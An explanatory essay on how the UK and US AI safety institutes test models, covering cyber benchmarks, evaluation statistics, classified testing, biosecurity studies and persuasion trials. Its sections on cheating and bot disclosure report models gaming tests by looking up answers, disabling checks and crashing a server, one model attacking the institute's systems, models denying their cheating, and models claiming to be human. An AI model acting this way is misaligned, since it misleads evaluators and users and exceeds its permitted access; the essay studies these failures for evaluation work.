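AISI and CAISI were faster with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which nobody could have withdrawn the model. The institutes published their joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real security flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. A model receives a vulnerable version and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, whereas the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, a difference far too large to be luck.

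The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI used to test Mythos. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative.

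The quick evaluation was incomplete, because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the institutes run only some of their tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score depends on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error. ExploitBench scores can also differ between reports. Earlier in July, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a different score, 21.4%, and the set-up or scoring has probably changed since.

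### When is a lead real?

Suppose that model A solves 120 of 200 tasks (60%) and model B solves 132 (66%), with one attempt at each task. If a tester treats the scores as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so B's true lead could be anything from −3 to 15 points. A might well be the better model.

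But the models took the same 200 tasks, and the tester can do better by comparing them task by task. Tasks that both solve, or that both fail, don't help to separate the models. If only A solves *b* tasks and only B solves *c* tasks, out of *n* in total, the standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*. The same two scores can then lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | Standard error | 95% range for B's lead |
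|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models mostly fail the same tasks | 114 | 6 | 18 | 62 | 2.4 points | 1 to 11 points |
| The models fail different tasks | 76 | 44 | 56 | 24 | 5.0 points | −4 to 16 points |

In the top row, B is probably better. In the bottom row, either model could be better, and a user might do best to keep both. Readers can't do this calculation if a company publishes only its total score, but an institute that ran both models can, because it has the results for every task.

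The comparison also depends on what "better" means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions that the test samples.

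Repeating the test helps much more with benchmark accuracy. If the tester in the example ran all 200 tasks ten times, the standard error of the difference in benchmark accuracy would be at most 1.6 points, and a 6-point lead on those tasks would be statistically significant. But if those 200 tasks happened to suit B, only adding more tasks could correct for it, because every run would use the same 200. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes in its summary of the work.

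For most safety questions, the relevant measure is generalized accuracy, since criminals won't restrict themselves to an institute's tasks. AISI's method in the Trends Report is suited to measuring this because it counts each task as one observation, however often a model repeats it. But the margin of error is wide when there are few tasks. AISI's July comparison had only 8 expert-level tasks, and a score of 50% on 8 tasks can have a standard error of about 18 points.

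Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates both each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, much as CAISI's lag calculation does. They tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and it usually gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. However, it requires more assumptions, which testers have to check and disclose.

None of these statistics account for the token limit. Suppose A had been running out of tokens on long tasks. When the tester raises the limit tenfold, A solves 146 tasks (73%) and B solves 140 (70%), which reverses their ranking. AISI has found that newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens than older ones. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete hacking tasks that take a human about 40 minutes 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, it had the same success rate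 on tasks that take about 4 hours. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores at different limits. In its comparison of Chinese and American models' hacking skills, the Chinese models still matched the same American models at 50 million tokens, which makes those lags more believable.

Equal token limits can also be a poor basis for comparison because models' prices differ. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A criminal could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. For estimating misuse, it may be better to compare models at equal cost than at equal tokens.

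### Models that cheat on tests

An AI agent may pass a test without having the skill that the test measures. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, searched records of the centre's past tests and found models looking up solutions to hacking challenges on the internet and disabling the checks in programming tasks. In one of CAISI's hacking tests, models were meant to exploit a particular flaw, but some instead crashed the server by flooding it with traffic. Models succeeded this way in at least 4.8% of the test's records. On two other benchmarks, models cheated successfully in well under 1% of records.

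In the 200-task example, 4.8% is about 10 tasks, nearly all of B's 12-task lead. If B cheated and A didn't, the test would reward B for cheating, which NIST describes as effectively penalising the models that stick more closely to the intent of the instructions.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers attempts to cheat, including failed ones, and found that every model examined tried at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI's figures aren't comparable with CAISI's, which count only successes and use a broader definition of cheating. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's test systems, and set off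 a security alert.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI's staff therefore read test records by hand before publishing capability results, which takes time that the institutes don't always have. They say that, as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated their figures.

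Faults can also lower scores. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 test records and found quality issues that included refusals and problems with tools. Models differ in how often they refuse, so refusals too can change a ranking.

### Don't private organisations already do this?

Organizations outside government largely do this for released models. Epoch AI, a research group, Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, and Gray Swan, a security company, all publish comparisons of models from different developers. AISI uses their work. The Trends Report gives two estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones in general capability. It takes the four-month estimate from Artificial Analysis's index and the eight-month estimate from tests by the nonprofit METR. The attack competition behind AISI's finding on capability and robustness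 was a joint project with Gray Swan.

Private testers can also keep their questions secret, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with part of the abstract reasoning test that CAISI borrowed. So an institute that ranks released models on mathematics or programming is mostly duplicating other people's work. Because its comparative advantage is in other research, it should stop, except where it needs those scores to put a more specialised result in context.

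The institutes have more to offer in three situations. They can compare models before release, while a developer can still change its plans. They can test models without the filters that surround the public versions, as CAISI did with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A private tester using the public versions might measure the filters instead, and conclude that a well-guarded American model was worse at hacking than an unguarded Chinese one. The institutes can also use tasks that would be dangerous to publish, in areas such as biological weapons. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason.

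A developer could give a private evaluator the first two kinds of access. But to compare models, the evaluator would need that access from several competing developers at once, and each would have to trust it with an unreleased model that has some safeguards removed. CAISI and AISI already have such arrangements with several companies.

### Is it neutral to test mainly foreign models by name?

In December 2024, AISI and the American institute, then called US AISI, published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release (US AISI, 2024). Since the American institute became CAISI, all the evaluations of particular models in NIST's list of its updates have been of Chinese models. This fits CAISI's mandate, which includes assessing "adversary" systems and, according to NIST, helping to secure American dominance of international standards. An organisation with these instructions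 isn't a neutral judge of different companies' models.

There are also practical reasons for the pattern. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish its findings without permission, whereas it sees unreleased American models under agreements with their developers. CAISI's reports on Chinese models do name American models for comparison and give their scores for both safeguards and capability.

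CAISI has published results that favour Chinese models too. Its 2025 evaluation listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses, but it later found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. It also found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. In a hijacking attack, the attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. AISI agreed with CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking skills, which suggests that the capability measurements are sound, although AISI works closely with CAISI and isn't a disinterested check.

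The safeguard comparisons deserve more caution, because CAISI tested American models with the filters that the public gets but ran the Chinese ones on its own servers with no added filters. That comparison is right for someone who downloads the weights, as a criminal might, but CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own online services could give different results.

The larger bias is in the choice of what to test publicly. The 2025 evaluation measured how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives. That is a reasonable thing for an American agency to measure, but it gives buyers in other countries no equivalent information about American models. CAISI could correct much of this bias by publishing reports of the same length, with the same headings, on released American models, which it can test without special access.

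## What does classified knowledge add to the institutes' tests?

Classified knowledge can help testers choose realistic threats and recognise dangerous answers. It probably adds most to tests of nuclear risk, because governments keep weapon design secret. It adds least to ordinary hacking tests, where most techniques are public and anyone can see whether an attack worked. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes.

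Classified intelligence about what hostile states and terrorist groups are attempting helps testers decide which threats to examine. Weapons specialists with classified knowledge know which steps people have failed at in the past, so they can focus on those and drop questions that are hard but irrelevant. They can also tell whether an answer would work, which a university scientist may be unable to judge. Some questions have classified answers, so only people with a security clearance can mark them.

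Suppose a model gives 100 answers to questions about a weapon, and university scientists judge 40 of them dangerous. Specialists with access to classified records find that 30 of those 40 contain an error that would defeat the attempt. They also find 5 dangerous answers among the 60 that the scientists thought harmless. So 15 answers are dangerous, and the scientists missed a third of them and raised 30 false alarms. A developer who relied on the scientists' judgments would block a lot of legitimate science and still leave 5 dangerous answers available.

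However, if a developer's staff have no security clearance, testers may be able to tell them that an answer is dangerous but not which part makes it so. The developer then has to guess how much to block.

### Hacking

GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is Britain's main source of classified knowledge about hackers. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps companies and the public defend themselves. GCHQ's American counterpart, the NSA, spies on foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks.

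Grading a hacking test takes little judgement, since the model either gets into the system or doesn't. AISI could grade Mythos Preview's attacks without classified intelligence, but it couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended systems. A security agency could help with that, because it knows how strong real defences are and what attackers can already do without AI.

The NSA may already be collecting this evidence. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the agency is using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The results would bear directly on the question AISI left open, but the NSA is unlikely to publish them. The NSA also has its own interest in the results,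 because part of its job is to break into foreign networks and it may want to use the same abilities that would alarm a safety tester.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI, and on whether people who find flaws in AI safeguards should report them as they would report software bugs. Those publications don't show how much GCHQ's intelligence influences which tasks AISI chooses for its own hacking tests.

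### Chemical and biological weapons

Nobody can safely try out a model's instructions for a biological weapon, so testers need experts to judge them. Much of the underlying science is public, but classified knowledge includes records of past weapons programmes and their failures, and intelligence about who is trying to build weapons now. Much of the British government's expertise is at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, while the US government's is spread across several departments and their laboratories.

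The chemical and biological team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). This lets AISI act on results that it can't publish.

Private testers can do a good deal here too. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release, including a version with no biological safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused them throughout.

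Classified knowledge matters more for estimating how much a model's help would improve an attacker's chances than for checking whether the model refuses, which testers can do without it.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for government involvement. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design is secret in the United States from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. A company therefore can't just hire a physicist to write test questions and correct answers. The relevant specialists work for the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American stockpile, and for the department's national laboratories.

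Anthropic began working with the NNSA in 2024, and in August 2025 it announced that they had built a nuclear-risk classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA's experts drew up indicators that separate questions about making weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned these indicators into the classifier, which sorted about 96% of artificial conversations correctly in preliminary tests. Anthropic began using it on conversations with its Claude models.

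With this method, the experts could share a list of warning signs without revealing the secrets behind them. But a test score of 96% is a poor guide to performance in daily use, because nearly all questions people ask about nuclear subjects are innocent. If a classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of 100,000 innocent conversations, reviewers would have to read 1,000 false alarms to find perhaps a handful of real ones.

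The partnership was between Anthropic and the NNSA, so a company and cleared experts can evidently work together without an institute. An institute becomes more useful when several companies need the same help, or when someone has to compare their models.

### TRAINS and CAISI's unclassified role

CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so it depends on other agencies for classified knowledge. It works with them mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US institute set up in November 2024. The founding members included the Defense Department's AI office, the NSA and the Energy Department (Defense One, *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security*, 2024). The Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also joined. Ten national laboratories took part, according to PNNL (2024), which is one of them.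 By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that TRAINS covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its membership suits the work, because CAISI has agreements with developers and the other agencies know about the threats. But a list of members and subjects doesn't show how many tests the agencies have run together or how good those tests were.

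Such a group has two obvious ways to work. Cleared experts can design harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones, and CAISI can run the harmless tasks as unclassified tests. Or the agencies can run classified tests themselves and give CAISI only the conclusion. The first approach lets outsiders examine more, though they still have to trust the experts' judgment that the harmless tasks are good substitutes.

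### The classified hacking benchmark

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA together write and maintain the classified benchmark in the June 2026 executive order, according to the Federal Register. The think tank CNAS (2026) called this structure a "three-headed hydra". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can advise on the test but doesn't control it.

The three agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. "Such a determination" could mean the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never see the result for its own model.

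The White House said in August that the testing framework was complete, but little is known about how the agencies have used the benchmark since then. That month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies the agency was talking to, or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating.

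The White House told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models. On the same day, a senior cyber official called for the worldwide adoption of American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The NSA can download an open-weight model after its release, but by then nobody can withdraw it. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for these models than for closed ones, so the exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds.

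Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that giving the government access is voluntary but being labelled a covered model isn't, and that developers "can't see or contest" the benchmark. The NSA can only test models it can access, though, so a developer that refuses access probably delays the label until release. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually can on a federal standard. It also warns that a foreign developer might face trouble at home for submitting a model to an American spy agency.

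### Who should check the NSA's work?

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No qualified person outside the process can catch an error. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research and development centers. These are nonprofit research bodies that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

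The NSA's defenders would probably reply that the agency knows better than anyone what dangerous hacking looks like. A second assessor would also use up part of a 30-day testing period and give more people access to secrets and to a valuable unreleased model. The federation accepts that there would be drawbacks but considers them manageable, because the centers already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

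I think the federation is right that somebody should check the benchmark, but its choice of assessor solves only part of the problem. The centers don't depend on money from AI developers, because their contracts restrict outside work, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Energy Department's laboratories, ten of which joined TRAINS at the start, are funded separately and have many cleared staff. They would be more independent of the NSA but less specialised in hacking.

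An assessor could review the benchmark once, before the agencies use it, and recheck a sample of decisions afterwards. It wouldn't have to repeat every test, and its work would take no time out of the 30 days.

### Threat research that AISI can publish

AISI published two biology studies on 26 October 2026 that show how much an institute can do openly. Both examine whether common safeguards keep biological AI tools away from people who would misuse them. These tools are specialised models that, for example, predict how a protein behaves or design a new one.

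The first study is about data filtering, in which developers leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained some versions on all the data, some without any data on viruses, and some without only the data on viruses that infect humans.

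Filtering made the models worse at predicting the properties of virus proteins and had little effect on other proteins. Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better, but scaling up a model trained without virus proteins produced only 36% of the improvement on viruses that scaling up an unfiltered model did. On everything else, it produced 99% of the improvement. The protection was uneven, with one family of viruses accounting for more than three-quarters of the largest model's measured loss on one test.

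The protection was also cheap to remove. The researchers restored nearly all the lost performance by training the filtered models further on the missing data, which took less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the data for this kind of model is public. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may be a more serious obstacle in much larger models.

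The study measured how well the models made predictions, and nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the risk of harm from that. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance. They published their methods but withheld the trained models, the filtered data and the code for further training.

Universities, nonprofits and the private company Scale AI studied this weakness before AISI did, as Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. But Maiwald and colleagues trained matching filtered and unfiltered models from scratch, which let them measure what filtering had removed. That takes a lot of computing power, and they had access to Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British supercomputer.

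The second study concerns developers who keep a tool's code private. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black had argued in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI coding agents could help people get round safeguards by building harmful biological tools themselves. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), AISI and SecureBio tested whether agents could rebuild existing tools from published descriptions. They gave four agents the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either a paper's abstract or its full text, but no internet access. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full text, for 72 attempts in all.

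| Tool | Agents' average scores, as a share of the original tool's score | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A private tool for designing molecules | 99% to 102% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 68% to 110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | 0% to 23% for three agents, about 100% for the fourth | $31.24 |

The fourth agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, got a misleading score on RFdiffusion3 because it returned known protein structures from a table it had built, instead of training a tool to generate new ones. The researchers concluded that no agent had clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. The original training code also scored 0% when they ran it for 12 hours, so the time limit may explain some of the failures.

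Keeping details private gave little protection. On ProteinMPNN, the agents averaged 92% with the full paper and 84.5% with only the abstract. Scores on the molecule tool barely differed, though nearly every attempt reached the maximum. Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN from their training, since an automated check found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts. Each score also covers only one function of a tool. Producing chemically valid molecules, for instance, doesn't show that any of them would have any effect.

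### When is secrecy worth the cost?

The RFdiffusion3 result shows what outsiders lose when a test is secret. Anyone who saw only the score would think that GPT-5.6 Sol had rebuilt the most complex tool in the study. The researchers caught the problem, and readers can see how they caught it and decide whether they agree. NSA staff may be just as careful with the classified benchmark, but nobody outside can tell, and some models passed CAISI's own unclassified hacking tests by crashing a server.

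AISI keeps its high-risk tasks out of models' training data by not publishing them, which doesn't require formal classification, and it can still publish its methods and general results. Classification is worth the drawbacks mainly where testers need secret facts to write the tasks or mark the answers, as they do for nuclear weapons and some chemical and biological questions. In hacking, the strongest argument for it is that the NSA needs secret knowledge of defences and attackers to set a sensible threshold.

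Even then, the agencies could keep the tasks and the threshold secret and publish much of the rest, including the number of tasks, the token limit, the margin of error and the checks for cheating. These details would give attackers little help, but they would let outside experts spot a benchmark that was too small or that stopped models before they had finished.

The agencies could also compare the classified benchmark with an open one. The NSA would run its test on a dozen released models, CAISI would run unclassified hacking tests on the same models, and they would publish only how closely the two rankings agreed. If the rankings disagreed, the public would learn that either classified knowledge changes the results or one of the tests is faulty. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because more capable models tend to do better on any test. The comparison also couldn't show whether the NSA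 had set its threshold correctly, so a cleared assessor would still have to check that.

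## Why do the institutes run large studies of how AI affects people?

Institutes run experiments with people because tests of a model alone can't show how people will react to it. An argument that looks persuasive may not change readers' minds, and correct laboratory instructions may be useless to a beginner. Some effects are also so small that researchers need thousands of participants to tell them from chance. AISI has studied persuasion, advice and companionship with such experiments. CAISI is drafting guidance on how to measure whether AI makes people better at a task.

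Surveys alone can't settle these questions. Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to a chatbot companion every day are lonelier than other people. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to use one. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the chatbot or not, so the two groups should be about equally lonely at the start. If one group is clearly lonelier at the end, the chatbot probably caused the difference.

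### How many people does an experiment need?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot shifts opinion by 1 point on a 100-point scale. People's opinions vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the shift. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold, which means that researchers would wrongly report an effect 5% of the time if the chatbot had none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a shift that really is 1 point. The result is 2 × 7.84 × 625 = 9,800 people per group, or nearly 20,000 altogether.

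Because the formula squares the shift, an effect half as large needs four times as many people:

| True shift | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 100 |
| 5 points | about 390 |
| 2 points | about 2,450 |
| 1 point | about 9,800 |
| 0.5 points | about 39,200 |

A study that is too small can also exaggerate an effect. With 100 people per group, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true shift is 1 point, any study of this size that finds a significant shift in the right direction will overstate it at least sevenfold.

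Researchers need fewer participants if they also ask for people's opinions beforehand. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the number of people needed to 36% of the original, or about 3,500 per group. That is still a large experiment, and each extra model or technique compared needs another group.

A 1-point shift would hardly matter to one person. But a popular chatbot could have the same effect on millions of voters at once, and some elections are close enough for that to matter.

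### The persuasion experiments

AISI's largest experiments tested how well chatbots change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, conducted between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers came from AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, and *Science* published the paper in December 2025.

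Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue, talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The study used 19 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and 707 issues balanced between left and right. Participants exchanged between two and ten messages with the chatbot. They could leave after two and still get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

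In the third experiment, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by AI instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A study of a few hundred people could have detected effects this large. Hackenburg and colleagues needed far more people because they wanted to know what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another, and the differences between chatbots are much smaller.

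| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points | Higher when later training was the same, mixed among leading models |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |
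| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points over a basic instruction | −16 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o, compared with other instructions |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. That difference had a larger effect than the 3.2 points the study predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. However, the researchers estimated the sizes of the commercial models and couldn't see how companies had trained them.

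The reward model was a second AI system that predicted how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. The chatbot produced at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the participant's mind most. This method raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group with little computing power could therefore build a very persuasive chatbot, and an institute that tested only frontier models would miss it.

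Hackenburg and colleagues tested a common worry, that AI will tailor political arguments to each voter. They tried three methods of personalisation, using people's earlier opinions and details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. Showing this took a large sample, because a small study would probably have detected no effect and left open whether the true effect was zero or 5 points.

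The researchers also compared eight ways of arguing. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Storytelling and other techniques did less well, and two established ones did worse than the plain instruction. These were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

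Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average set-up.

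False claims may be a side effect of making more claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Telling one model to make information up didn't make it significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had agreed to discuss politics and had nothing competing for their attention during the nine-minute conversations. Voters at home can end a conversation whenever they like, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many would choose to start one. The experiments also measured stated opinions, not votes. In a later paper, Hackenburg and three colleagues reported that AI can persuade people to take political action.

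Hackenburg and colleagues had suggested that AI might become more persuasive than the best human persuaders because it can produce a lot of information quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades people better than experts do in written conversations, where fast writing is an obvious advantage.

### Political information, advice and companionship

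Most chatbots aren't set up to persuade people, so AISI has also studied the effects of ordinary use. In September 2025, it described a large study of people who use chatbots to learn about politics. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people in the UK and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to look for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election.

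The team then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, who researched political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This is consistent with the persuasion experiments, because a chatbot told to win an argument behaves differently from one answering questions. But trials of this size could miss a difference of a point or two between chatbots and search.

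Luettgau and colleagues studied personal advice from GPT-4o in a trial with 2,302 people. Participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with it, while a comparison group had a casual conversation with it. Afterwards, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it. Two to three weeks later, they reported no higher well-being than the comparison group. The 75% figure is self-reported, and some of those people may have already been planning to do what GPT-4o advised.

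AISI needed a longer experiment to study companionship. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 3,532 people for trials that included four weeks of repeated conversations. The researchers adjusted the models internally to make them more or less eager to form a relationship with users. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking models at first but less over time, even as they became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their mental health or social lives.

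Wanting something more while enjoying it less can be an early sign of dependence, but four weeks is too short to show whether participants would become dependent. Many people could be affected. In a survey for AISI's Trends Report, about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and about 4% said they did so every day.

A survey can't produce Kirk's result, since people who choose an affectionate chatbot differ from those who don't. A company could run the same experiment on its own users, but if it found that a less affectionate chatbot was better for them, it might lose money by acting on the finding or even publishing it.

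### Do people know when they are talking to a machine?

People may share private information more freely, or trust advice too much, if they don't know they are talking to an AI system. The AI Security Institute gives these as reasons for testing whether models identify themselves as AI when asked. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues published such a test, *RealityTest*, in June 2026. It covers five languages in text and speech and uses questions from people, whereas earlier tests mostly used English text and machine-written questions.

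According to AISI's summary, reposted by the blog Stephen's Lighthouse, people wrote 3,152 questions for the test. Only 31% asked directly whether the speaker was an AI. Others asked about the speaker's life, for example whether it was married, or asked for something only a human could do, such as appear on a video call. A developer that trained its model to be honest only when someone asks "Are you an AI?" would therefore miss most of the ways people try to find out.

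Collecting realistic questions takes many people, but one researcher can test the models. *Is This a Bot?*, which Wynne wrote alone, tested eight leading models. All eight hid that they were AI when the business using them told them to, and seven claimed to be human without that instruction when the task rewarded it. An institute adds most to this work by collecting the human data, which other researchers can reuse.

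### What is an uplift study?

Uplift studies usually use the same method, a randomised trial, to compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Institutes want them mainly for dangerous skills, because a model can score well on biology questions and still be little help to a beginner who can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

Large studies of how AI affects people are hard to run well. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and found problems at every stage, from design to interpretation. For example, people in the comparison group may secretly use AI, and developers may release new models halfway through. The paper describes solutions such as standard libraries of tasks and test systems that record the exact version of everything the researchers used. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the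 same team argues for using uplift studies as evidence for decisions about frontier AI.

Standards for these trials are only now emerging. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, borrow four principles from social science. A trial should have sound statistics, show that AI caused the difference, measure the skill it is meant to measure, and produce results that apply outside the experiment. They add a fifth, that other researchers should be able to check and repeat the work.

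The US government is writing its own guidance, and CAISI published the first public draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so the recommendations may still change. An earlier NIST draft explains part of the need for the guidance. It found automated tests less effective when a person is involved in the task, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

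CAISI is well suited to write such a standard because its parent agency specialises in measurement. If every team chooses its own tasks and definition of success, nobody can tell whether a larger effect in a later trial comes from a better model or an easier test.

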